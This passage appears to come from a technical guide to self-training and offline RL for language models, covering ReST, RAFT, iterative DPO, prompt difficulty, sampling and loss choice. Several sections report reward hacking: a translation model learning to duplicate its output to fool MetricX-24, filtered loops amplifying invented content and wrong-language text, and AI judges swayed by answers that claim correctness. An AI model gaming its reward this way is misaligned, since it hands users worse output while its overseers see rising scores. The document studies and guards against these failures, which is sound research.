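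The reward model was Metric X, a network that predicts translation quality. Unlike most reward models in RLHF, it learns from ratings instead of pairwise choices. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes training a later version by regression on scores that human raters gave to individual translations. Such a model makes it easier to justify a single threshold for all sentences, since a score of 0.9 should mean roughly the same quality for each one.

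Gulcehre and colleagues chose a version of Metric X that takes only the source sentence and the candidate translation as input, not a human reference translation. A reference-based score is higher for translations that resemble the reference, even where the reference is wrong, which makes it hard to discover translations better than the reference. They acknowledge that a score without a reference is easier to exploit.

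With the threshold for each source sentence set at a percentile of its own candidates' scores, reward rose with the percentile and levelled off after the 90th. The results were similar to those with a single threshold for all sentences, so the risk that a single threshold would leave hard sentences with too few training examples seems to have mattered little for this data and reward model.

### Reward on German-English

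The most complete results are for German-English, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 100. The last row shows Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an online algorithm that trains on freshly sampled answers and limits the size of each update.

| Training | Mean reward | Distinct samples, as reported (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 70.9 | 16 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 | 16 |
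| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 16 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 32 |
| PPO | 71.6 | 24 |

Training on the whole batch without a filter raised the mean by 1.0. A model that fits its own unfiltered samples exactly should not change, so this small gain probably comes from the sampling temperature, which gave the batch a larger share of high-probability translations. Filtering added another 5.9 points. The second Grow step added 5.3 more, because the improved model produced better candidates than the supervised model. On the internal dataset, a second Grow step added only 0.8.

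Every additional Improve step raised the reward on all three datasets. The cause of the gains is less clear, because each extra step brought both a stricter threshold and another half a million gradient steps. When Gulcehre and colleagues ran a single Improve step and moved the threshold from each sentence's mean score towards its maximum, reward rose substantially, which suggests that strictness explains a good part of the gains. Someone with a limited training budget could reasonably try one strict filter before building a five-step schedule.

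The trained models also benefited from best-of-N sampling at inference time. The best ReST variant needed fewer than 10 samples to match the supervised model's best of 200. With 200 samples, ReST reached the maximum reward of 1, above the score of the human reference translations. This is weak evidence of superhuman translation, because the reward is capped at 1 and choosing the highest-scoring of 200 samples also selects translations that the reward model overrates.

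The same caution applies to all the reward figures. The experiment used Metric X to filter the training data, choose the checkpoints and compute the final scores, so the rise from 70.9 to 83.1 shows that the loop optimises Metric X. Other measures are needed to establish whether the translations improved.

### Simple likelihood training beat the other losses

Gulcehre and colleagues swapped several offline reinforcement learning losses into the Improve step. GOLD is a policy-gradient method designed to learn from stored demonstrations. Offline actor-critic trains a second network, a *value function*, to predict the reward that a partly written translation will eventually receive, and reinforces tokens that lead to higher reward than predicted. BVMPO also uses a value function, and adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the supervised model. The researchers lowered the penalty's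 coefficient from 1 to 0.00001 over the course of training.

With one Grow step and one Improve step on Chinese-English, every loss beat the supervised baseline, and the likelihood loss reached the highest reward. GOLD also improved with more Improve steps, but its reward stayed below that of the likelihood loss in every setting. The likelihood loss also did best on German-English.

Two other families of methods did not help. Q-learning, which estimates the return from each possible next token, produced policies worse than the supervised model even when training started from that model. The model chooses among 32,000 tokens at each step, and earlier work had found offline Q-learning difficult with so many actions. Return-conditioned training includes the desired reward in the model's input so that the model will produce an answer that earns it. This did not notably improve on supervised training,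 which fits earlier findings that such methods learn poor policies when rewards are sparse and continuous.

Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the simplest loss performed best partly because value functions are generally hard to learn. A translation gets one reward at the end, and the network has to learn which tokens contributed to it. Their own measurements weaken this explanation slightly. On the training data, the value functions ranked translations almost exactly as the reward model did, with a rank correlation above 99% by one measure, so the networks could fit the rewards at least for translations they had seen. Another of their explanations seems at least as plausible, which is that text generation has no randomness in its outcomes. Once a translation is complete, its score is fixed, so a filter can use that score directly instead of predicting it.

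The ranking of the losses has a limit, however, which is that Gulcehre and colleagues ranked them by reward.

### What human raters preferred

Human raters compared each ReST variant with the supervised model. They saw a source sentence with one translation from each model and scored both translations from 0 to 6. All the variants scored significantly higher than the supervised model, so the loop did produce better translations.

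But the variants' ranking by human score differed from their ranking by reward. Raters preferred one Grow step, although the second had raised the reward further. BVMPO also did well with raters despite its lower reward. Gulcehre and colleagues credit its value function and KL penalty with preventing the policy from overfitting to the reward model. Choosing the loss and the number of Grow steps by reward alone would have led to likelihood training with two Grow steps, which was not the variant raters liked best.

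"Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling" attributes this to the reward model becoming less reliable as the policy moves away from the one that generated the original data. The paper suggests retraining the reward model on newly rated samples between Grow steps, but does not test this.

Individual scores support the explanation. The reward scores were fairly consistent for translations that people rated above 3 but varied far more for those rated 3 or below, so some poor translations received high rewards. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the reward model had seen too few bad translations, because its training data came from a competition among good translation systems. Such errors are harmful under a strict filter, since a threshold of 0.99 admits any bad translation that the model overrates enough to pass.

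They had looked for faults in advance using hand-made cases, such as shuffled or repeated sentences, which they called unit tests. These tests showed that repeating a translation sometimes raised its score, whether or not the translation was good.

Later versions of the metric dealt with this fault, at least in tests. Juraska and colleagues measured how often the metric scores a doubled translation below the original. Without a reference, the 2023 version did so 88% of the time and the 2024 version 98%. With a reference, the figures were 38% and 99%. The researchers had prepared artificial examples of doubled translations for training, but found that a broader mix of ordinary human ratings was enough.

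Training against the newer metric nevertheless brought the problem back. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used MetricX-24 as the only reward for a model with half a billion parameters, and the model learned to write every translation twice. MetricX-24 can work with or without a reference, and Liu and colleagues believe that it treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. Larger models did not learn to do this. A test on a fixed set of doubled sentences could not have predicted the result, because training steered the policy toward whatever form of repetition still scored well.

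The metric and human raters also still disagree. The Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes models with up to 27 billion parameters. The team first trained them on human translations and on a larger model's outputs, using MetricX to choose the best of 128 samples, and then applied reinforcement learning with several rewards at once. MetricX scores improved on all 55 language pairs. Professional translators checked ten pairs and confirmed the improvement for most of them, but found no gain for translation into German. For Japanese to English, the largest model's error score rose from 11.6 before this training to 13.4 after it, mainly because the model mistranslated names.

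### How far the comparison with PPO reaches

In the ReST experiments, PPO ended only 0.7 points above the supervised model in reward, and its BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points. BLEU measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference. ReST's BLEU score did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues interpret PPO's fall as possible *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model. It looks more like a training run that went wrong, because reward hacking should produce a high reward and PPO's barely rose.

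The baseline's design suggests some likely causes. Gulcehre and colleagues took it from *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, in which Donato, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained PPO on the same German-English dataset with BLEU as the reward. Their version limits each update but has no KL penalty, so nothing pulls the policy back towards the supervised model over a long run. ReST has a built-in restraint, because all the training text in its first round comes from the supervised model or human translators.

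Their PPO also normalises rewards across a mixture of sentences. Translations of hard sentences then receive mostly negative values and translations of easy ones mostly positive values, however good they are for their sentence. Donato and colleagues saw "catastrophic drops in performance" with PPO and blamed this type of normalisation for such drops. Their own algorithm, MAD, compares each translation with others of the same sentence. It scored 32.1 BLEU on German-English, against 31.0 for PPO and 30.1 for supervised training. A stronger online method was therefore available a year before ReST, and it also came from DeepMind. (Switching PPO to the same normalisation gave mixed results in their early tests, so this may not be the whole story.)

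Some loss of BLEU is normal when a learned metric supplies the reward, but a fall of nearly 8 points is much larger than usual. When Donato and colleagues trained MAD on BLEURT, a neural metric, it scored 29.5 BLEU, slightly below the supervised model.

The sample counts also differ, though not always in ReST's favour. With one Grow step, ReST reached 77.8 using a third fewer distinct samples than PPO, and this is the fair comparison. Its score of 83.1 took a third more samples than PPO used. (The 16 million reported for the supervised model is puzzling, because that model trains only on the original sentence pairs, of which Donato and colleagues count 164,000.) Reusing a batch saves generation and scoring, but ReST did far more training in exchange. Its four Improve steps of 500,000 gradient steps each total 2 million, while Donato and colleagues stopped their runs after 200,000 at most.

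The comparison therefore shows only that, on one small dataset with one small model, repeated training on a filtered batch earned much more reward than one PPO set-up without a KL penalty. The raters never scored PPO's translations, so there is no human evidence on how the two methods compare.

A policy trained on filtered samples can still hack its reward. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used RAFT, which Gulcehre and colleagues describe as a special case of ReST with one Improve step per Grow step. The loop sampled eight translations of each sentence, trained on the best one and repeated this for 10 or 20 rounds. In three of four settings, the reward rose while quality, as measured by BLEURT, eventually fell, in the worst case from 59.4 to 41.4.

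The cause was a handful of errors that the reward model scored highly. For one sentence about whisky, a correct translation scored 2.84, while a version with five invented rules for responsible drinking scored 5.60. Such outputs were rare at first, but the filter selected them, so each new model produced more of them. He et al. then rejected any translation that had an implausible length or was in the wrong language, and in that worst case BLEURT rose to 65.9 instead of falling. Their loop ran for many more rounds than ReST's and mixed in no human translations, and either difference could explain why ReST kept its BLEU score.

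Online training did better in a more recent comparison on translation. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, an online algorithm that, like MAD, scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. They used a KL penalty and a reward that combined MetricX with checks on language and word coverage. Averaged over 1,414 language directions, GRPO raised a variant of BLEU from 17.27 to 19.49. One round of fine-tuning on the best of 32 samples, with the same reward, raised it to 18.82, about 70% of GRPO's gain.

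The online result depended on the checks. With MetricX as the only reward, GRPO produced text in the wrong language 92% of the time. The offline side of the comparison had only one round, without rising thresholds or a second batch from the improved model. In the ReST experiments, that second batch had added almost as much reward as all the filtering in the first round.

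## Generating the samples and choosing which to keep

The ReST experiments mainly compared thresholds and losses. Generating the samples comes first, and requires choosing the prompts, the model that answers them, the number of answers and the sampling temperature. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) measured how several of these choices affected the best-of-N loop of the same name, which He and colleagues later ran on translation.

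The RAFT experiments started from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning it on the human-preferred answers in a public conversation dataset. Each round used 2,048 new prompts and two epochs of training, and the rounds continued until the reward stopped rising. With N = 32, the mean reward on unseen prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 1.87 for the human-preferred answers. PPO reached 2.08, but to save memory it trained only a small set of added weights, whereas RAFT trained the whole model. On 100 prompts, human raters preferred RAFT's answer 66 times and PPO's 14 times. Against a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty, the count was 44 to 32, a gap that chance could easily produce.

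### Which prompts to use

The easiest way to get prompts is to reuse those from earlier supervised fine-tuning, though Lambert warns that reusing all of them can cause some overfitting. Most of the recent work on prompts is about their difficulty.

When answers are scored pass or fail, a prompt's difficulty is its pass rate $p$, the policy's chance of answering it correctly. Methods that compare good and bad answers to the same prompt, such as GRPO and iterative DPO, get no training signal from a prompt whose answers all pass or all fail. With 8 samples, a prompt yields both passing and failing answers 99% of the time if its pass rate is 50%, but only 15% of the time if its pass rate is 2% or 98%. *DARE* (2026) therefore favours prompts near 50%, where the reward variance $p(1-p)$ peaks, but keeps some easy and hard ones so that the model does not lose easy skills.

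A loop that trains only on passing answers should use harder prompts than that. Suppose, optimistically, that one accepted answer is enough to raise the pass rate on its prompt to 1. The expected gain from N samples is then

$$(1-p)\,\big[1-(1-p)^N\big]$$

which is the room for improvement times the chance of accepting at least one answer. It peaks at a pass rate of 24% for N = 8 and 10% for N = 32, so the right difficulty depends on the sampling budget.

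*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes a filter in which a weak and a strong model each attempt every prompt 16 times. The filter drops a prompt if the weak model succeeds at least 15 times. It also drops a prompt if the strong model never succeeds, because the reference answer may be wrong.

In a growing-batch loop, the last round's scores already provide a pass rate for each prompt. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) uses past results to pick prompts with pass rates near 50% without extra sampling. Old pass rates can be misleading, so *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) adds a check with the current model. Most of the prompts this check rejected were relatively easy.

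Other shortcuts use only the prompt. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text. Low-perplexity prompts had higher pass rates and the model learned more from them at first, but high-perplexity prompts eventually gave better results on a competition maths test. Such a score may partly reflect prompt length, so it is worth checking for this. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), the prompts selected for one model averaged 262 tokens, compared with 99 for the whole dataset, and the score was no longer linked to difficulty after a correction for length.

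Preference training with a reward model appears to work better on easier prompts. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, ranked about 61,000 prompts by difficulty, using the mean reward of 10 sampled answers. Mean rewards are not strictly comparable between prompts, but this ranking agreed with GPT-4o's difficulty labels in over 85% of cases. They then ran DPO on the best and worst of 5 answers to each prompt. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the hardest quarter raised its length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark from 18.1% to 24.2%, while training on the same number of easier prompts raised it to 29.5%. Dropping the hardest quarter from the full set also improved the result slightly.

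Choosing the preferred answer to a hard prompt from 20 samples instead of 5 did not help, and neither did taking it from a 70-billion-parameter model. This suggests that the problem is not simply that the best of 5 answers is still bad. The gap nearly vanished for a stronger policy of the same size, so pruning hard prompts is worth testing on a weak model but may not help a strong one.

### Which model should generate

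The current policy writes the answers by default, but a larger model can write them instead. Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-Neo-2.7B, whose mean reward started at −1.23. Training the model on its own best answers raised its mean reward to 0.21, while training it on LLaMA-7B's best answers raised it to 0.74.

The advantage is smaller when the policy can already do the task. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) sampled 10 solutions to each school maths problem and kept one correct solution per problem. A 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 41.9% to 52.5% after training on 2,000 of its own solutions, and to 54.0% after training on 2,000 from a 9-billion-parameter model. With 4,000 examples, it did better on its own solutions (54.8%) than on the larger model's (53.1%). The test had only 500 questions, so neither gap is strong evidence of a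 difference. Training on 2,000 human-written solutions raised accuracy only to 45.5%.

Including answers that the policy did not generate also makes the batch off-policy from the first gradient step, so the acceptance rate no longer estimates how far training will move the policy.

### How many answers to sample

If each answer is good with probability $p$, the chance that N independent answers include a good one is $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p$ = 2%, 32 samples find at least one 48% of the time and 100 samples 87% of the time. Across 10,000 such prompts, the cost rises steeply:

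| Answers per prompt | Total answers | Prompts with a good answer | Extra answers per extra prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80,000 | 1,492 | 54 |
| 32 | 320,000 | 4,761 | 73 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 8,674 | 174 |
| 200 | 2,000,000 | 9,824 | 869 |

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated about 35,000 maths solutions per hour with a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, the second row takes 9 hours and the third takes 29 hours. Long reasoning takes more time to generate. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that generation took about half the time of each online training step when answers were fairly short, and they cite reports of over 90% for long ones.

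An average success rate of 2% can hide prompts that will never be solved, however many samples are drawn. If half the prompts have a success rate of 4% and the other half zero, 32 samples per prompt solve 36% of the prompts and 100 samples solve 49%, but the share solved can never exceed 50%.

Sampling in stages requires fewer answers. Drawing 32 answers per prompt, then 68 more only for prompts with no good answer yet, reaches the same 87% with 676,000 answers instead of a million. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses stages of 2, 10 and 100 attempts, which reduces sampling most on easy prompts.

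Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, derive an allocation from the noise in the training gradient. Leaving aside a correction for nearly impossible prompts, the number of samples for prompt $i$ should satisfy

$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}$$

where $G_i$ is the typical size of the gradient from an accepted answer. With equal gradients, prompts with pass rates of 64%, 16% and 4% should get samples in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. The correction cuts the allocation to almost nothing as $p_i$ approaches zero, since such prompts may have wrong reference answers.

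The estimates of $p_i$ and $G_i$ come from pilot samples. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 36.4% to 39.6%, and training needed only a quarter to a half as many update steps. The step count does not include the computation used for the pilot samples. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the method sped up learning but left final accuracy about the same.

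With graded scores, there is always a best answer, and drawing more samples improves it at a diminishing rate. Dong and colleagues show that best-of-N's advantage over the mean grows no faster than $\sqrt{\ln N}$, so going from 8 to 32 samples raises that bound by only 29%. In their runs at a temperature of 0.85, N = 8, 16 and 32 gave final rewards of 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33. Training time grew more slowly than N. Runs at a temperature of 1.0 took 5 hours with 8 answers per prompt and 7 hours with 32, partly because the runs with 32 needed 10 to 12 rounds instead of 15 to 18.

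Searching for good answers can work better than drawing more independent samples, which waste most of their tokens if an early step is wrong. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to score partial solutions and a tree search to extend the most promising ones. At an equal budget, it found more correct answers than best-of-N on maths and science problems. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) restarts sampling partway through the highest-scoring answers, mostly from early points, which leave more of the answer to regenerate. It also drops prompts whose answers all get similar rewards. Both methods depend on the scorer more than plain sampling does, because its errors affect which answers are generated as well as which are kept.

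### Temperature: variety against quality

Selection needs candidates that differ. At a temperature of zero all N answers are identical, and if the temperature is too high most of them are bad. The RAFT experiments show the trade-off:

| Temperature | N | Reward of best-of-N before training | Final reward | Word variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 3.41 | 2.20 | 0.581 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 2.91 | 2.18 | 0.588 |
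| 1.0 | 8 | 2.48 | 2.14 | 0.605 |
| 1.0 | 32 | 3.43 | 2.29 | 0.611 |

Word variety is the share of distinct words in short stretches of text, and the starting model scored 0.597. Answers sampled at temperature 1.0 were more varied than those at 0.7, but before training it took the best of 32 to roughly match the best of 8 at 0.7. With N = 8 at both temperatures, 0.7 started well ahead, but its lead shrank to 0.06 by the end of training. At 0.7, the reward was far lower on test prompts than on training prompts, which suggests that training on more varied data generalises better.

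Dong and colleagues recommend the highest temperature at which the kept answers still read normally, with a larger N to make up for the lower average quality. They warn that their model may produce random symbols at temperatures above 1.0. A stronger model may tolerate higher temperatures, so it is better to read a sample of its answers than to copy the 1.0 limit.

Raising the sampling temperature varies the wording everywhere, including places where only one token is right. *Control the Temperature* (2025) uses a small classifier to decide, for each token, whether to sample or take the likeliest one. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) separates planning from solving. With four attempts at each hard programming problem, raising the planner's temperature gave the largest and most consistent gain in problems solved.

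### Which answers to keep

Suppose a batch has 1,000 easy, 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard prompts, with 32 answers to each prompt. Good answers score above 0.5 and bad ones score below it. The share of good answers is 80% for easy prompts, 20% for medium prompts and 2% for hard prompts.

| Rule | Kept: easy | Kept: medium | Kept: hard | Hard share of batch | Good among kept hard answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
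| Global threshold of 0.5 | 25,600 | 6,400 | 640 | 2% | 100% |
| Same threshold, at most 4 per prompt | 4,000 | 3,867 | 639 | 8% | 100% |
| Top eighth of each prompt's answers | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 33% | 16% |
| Best of 32 for each prompt | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 33% | 48% |

The global threshold fills 78% of the batch with answers to easy prompts and keeps no answers for 524 of the 1,000 hard prompts. The per-prompt rules treat all prompts equally but keep many bad answers to hard ones. A cap of one answer per prompt, which is best-of-N with a minimum score, is a sensible compromise. It keeps only good answers, and 19% of them are to hard prompts.

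Real datasets show the same imbalance. Tong and colleagues examined MetaMathQA, a popular set of machine-written solutions made by sampling every problem the same number of times. It had no solution for 51% of the hardest problems. Problems at that level were the most common in the original data, but they accounted for only 10.5% of the solutions.

Tong and colleagues instead kept sampling until each problem had 40 correct solutions or, under a second rule, a number proportional to its failure rate. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 590,000 examples in each case scored 39.7% on a hard maths test after equal sampling, 45.3% with equal numbers of correct solutions and 46.6% with the proportional rule. On an easier test, the three scores were within 1.4 points of each other. Models with a stronger mathematical background gained only about one point on average.

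Hard problems also needed several solutions each, because guaranteeing them just one did not noticeably help. About 5 million samples would have given 90% of problems their 40 solutions, but the team drew about 150 million to meet over 95% of its targets. They suspect a lower target would have worked nearly as well.

Capping the number of correct answers kept per prompt takes less compute because it needs no extra sampling. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to pick the one correct program from a short list. Training on every correct answer among 16 samples gave 51.2% accuracy, while keeping at most 5 per prompt gave 67.2%. They attribute the lower accuracy to overfitting on easy prompts.

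### Where the scores come from

Any selection rule is only as good as its scores.

| Source | Cost | Noise | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Highest | Raters disagree | Choosing the better of two wrong answers |
| Reward model | One short model run per answer | Repeatable scores, but many wrong rankings | Overrating length, repetition or invented detail |
| AI judge | A longer run per comparison, often two | Verdicts can change with the order of the answers | Favouring answers that claim to be correct |
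| Automatic checker | Usually low, once tests or reference answers exist | Very little | Passing right answers with wrong reasoning, or code with untested faults |

People would need over 5,000 hours to rate 320,000 answers at a minute each, so human judgements are normally used to train a reward model or audit another scorer. The RAFT reward model agreed with annotators on 75% of unseen comparisons.

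AI judges are more flexible but easier to mislead. Venkatkrishna and colleagues took correct programs and added a statement that they were incorrect. Of the verdicts that changed, 60% moved towards the wrong program with a 7-billion-parameter judge and 86% with a 32-billion-parameter judge, compared with about 50% if the changes were random. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4 judge every pair twice, with the order swapped. In the comparison that human raters also judged, the humans' score was 66 to 14 with 20 ties, and GPT-4's was 65 to 32 with 3 ties.

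Checkers make fewer errors, but on hard prompts those errors make up a larger share of the accepted solutions. Zhang and colleagues point out that models often reach the right final answer by chance, through wrong steps. Suppose a checker passes every sound solution and 2% of unsound ones. About 2% of the accepted solutions will be faulty if half of all solutions are sound, but about 49% will be if only 2% are sound. Drawing more samples does not change that proportion. For code, Venkatkrishna and colleagues note that test cases are scarce and that automatically written ones often cover too little.

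### What to inspect before training

Keeping only the highest-ranked samples makes rare flaws more common, just as it does rare good answers, if the reward model ranks them highly. Suppose 5% of samples contain a quirk that the reward model always ranks first. If the best of every 32 samples is kept, 81% of the kept answers will contain the quirk. A quirk in 1% of samples will appear in 27% of them. Reading a few dozen kept answers will reveal either quirk, whereas reading the same number of unfiltered samples may not.

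The most useful comparison is between kept and rejected answers to the same prompt, because differences between prompts then cancel out. The first thing to compare is length. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, training on easier prompts nearly doubled the average length of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers. The model's win rate rose by 21 points, but its length-adjusted win rate rose by only 11. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from length.

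It takes minutes to count repeated phrases, standard openings, headings, bullet points, wrong-language text and cut-off endings. Any that are much more common among the kept answers deserve a closer look, as do near-duplicates and the highest-scoring answers. Counting the kept answers for each prompt is also useful, as is listing the prompts that have none.

Lambert suggests a further test, which requires an extra training run. One copy of the model is trained on the selected answers and another on the same number of answers chosen at random from the same samples. If the first copy is no better on an independent measure, the scores or the samples contain no useful signal for those prompts.

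## Choosing the training loss

Once the answers are selected and scored, the Improve step needs a loss function to turn the scores into parameter updates. The main loss functions differ mostly in how they treat bad answers.

### The formulas

The simplest loss is the likelihood of the kept answers. If $K$ is the set of answers to prompt $x$ that passed the filter, training minimises

$$L_{\text{LL}} = -\sum_{y \in K} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

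A rejected answer does not appear in the formula. It becomes less likely only because probabilities must sum to 1.

Reward weighting keeps all $N$ answers and multiplies each term by a weight $w_i$, such as the reward or $e^{r_i/\beta}$:

$$L_{\text{RW}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

A bad answer gets a small weight, but the weight is still positive, so the loss never actively pushes the answer down.

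DPO does. It starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, in which the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley-Terry loss for a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ becomes

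$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

Its gradient raises $\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$ with equal strength, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. This strength starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks slowly. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket must reach 29 nats before the strength falls to a tenth of its initial value.

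A policy-gradient loss gives each answer a signed *advantage*, its reward relative to the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO uses

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad L_{\text{PG}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prompt's $N$ rewards, and $\rho_i$ is the importance weight, which implementations usually compute token by token. Answers above the mean go up and answers below it go down. Clipping limits both movements. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good answer gets no further push once it is 1.2 times as likely as under the behaviour policy, and a bad one gets none once it has fallen to 0.8 times.

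### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a batch contains one sample each of answers A, B, C and D, with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Each answer has its own adjustable logit, and all unsampled answers together form a fifth option. The table shows the probabilities after one gradient step with each loss, with the step size chosen so that A's probability rises from 10% to 20% in every case. The likelihood loss trains only on A, and DPO trains on A and D as a pair.

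| Answer | Before | Likelihood of best | Reward-weighted | DPO | Signed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | 10% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| B (0.6) | 20% | 18.2% | 24.9% | 20% | 24.0% |
| C (0.4) | 30% | 25.4% | 25.5% | 30% | 25.6% |
| D (0.1) | 20% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Never sampled | 20% | 18.2% | 14.1% | 20% | 20.2% |

The likelihood loss lowers the probability of every answer except A, and it lowers B exactly as much as D, although B is far better. Reward weighting distinguishes B from D, but it lowers the unsampled answers more than D, because D gets a small positive weight for being in the batch. If D had started at 2%, an exact fit to these weights would have raised it to 5%. With DPO, all the probability that A gains comes from D, and the loss does not use the scores of B and C. The signed advantage lowers D almost as much as DPO does and also moves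 probability from C to B.

A real network uses the same parameters for all answers, so raising or lowering the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others. This causes the main fault of DPO, discussed below.

### Iterative DPO

Iterative DPO puts the pairwise loss inside the growing-batch loop. An influential open recipe came from Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*. They started from Llama-3-8B, which they had fine-tuned on public instruction data, and ran three rounds:

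1. Take 20,000 prompts and sample 16 answers to each from the current policy, half at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7.
2. Score the answers with a reward model. Theirs had learned from a broad mixture of public comparison data.
3. Pair the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the pair if the two are identical.
4. Add the pairs to those from earlier rounds and train with DPO for two epochs at $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model is always the original fine-tuned model, so the penalty counts drift from the start of the run.
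5. Repeat with the new policy, and at the end choose the best checkpoint on a validation set.

Each round continued training the previous round's model. Restarting from the original model would have doubled the training time, and continuing from the previous one caused no visible loss of quality.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned model | One-off DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-adjusted win rate) | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 |
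| MT-Bench (chat, out of 10) | 7.69 | 8.17 | 8.46 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 |

The answers also grew much longer. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for every character shortened them by 42% and raised the AlpacaEval score to 38.1, but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 22.1.

These results do not show that iteration itself caused the improvement, because a reward model trained on a large collection of comparisons can pass on information that a one-off DPO run never had. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) removed this advantage by giving both methods the same data. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 4,700 dialogue prompts, with a larger reward model in place of human raters. The policy and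 the loop's own reward model started from the same checkpoint.

They also tested a cheaper alternative, DP3O, which generates no new answers. It trains a reward model on the original pairs and uses its predictions to soften the labels. If the reward model gives the preferred answer a probability $\hat p$ of winning, DP3O's target is $q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\hat p$ instead of 1, and the loss is

$$L = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

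With $q = 0.8$, the push stops at $m = 1.39$ and reverses beyond it. Ordinary DPO has no such stopping point.

| Method | Average win rate | With 30% of labels flipped | With 45% flipped | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

The win rates average comparisons against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred answers. Iteration helped even without extra preference data. Zhang, Zhou and Cai call DP3O's performance comparable to iterative DPO's, but in this experiment it closed only half the gap.

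They credit much of the loop's advantage to its separate reward model, which identified the best and worst of several answers more accurately than the scores implied by a DPO-trained policy did. The policy has far more freedom to fit individual pairs and, unlike the reward model, could memorise randomly flipped labels.

The collapse at 45% noise suggests a serious risk for anyone with poor comparison data. The win rate fell to 19.3% after the first round and dropped further in both later rounds. The reward model's rankings contained little reliable signal, but the loop still turned them into definite labels and trained on them.

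### Whether rejected answers help

Training on wrong answers adds surprisingly little to final accuracy on maths problems with an automatic checker. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that train on wrong answers with methods that don't. The table gives their average accuracy on three benchmarks.

| Training | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
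|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Likelihood of correct answers (RAFT) | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| The same with importance weights and clipping (RAFT++) | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | – |
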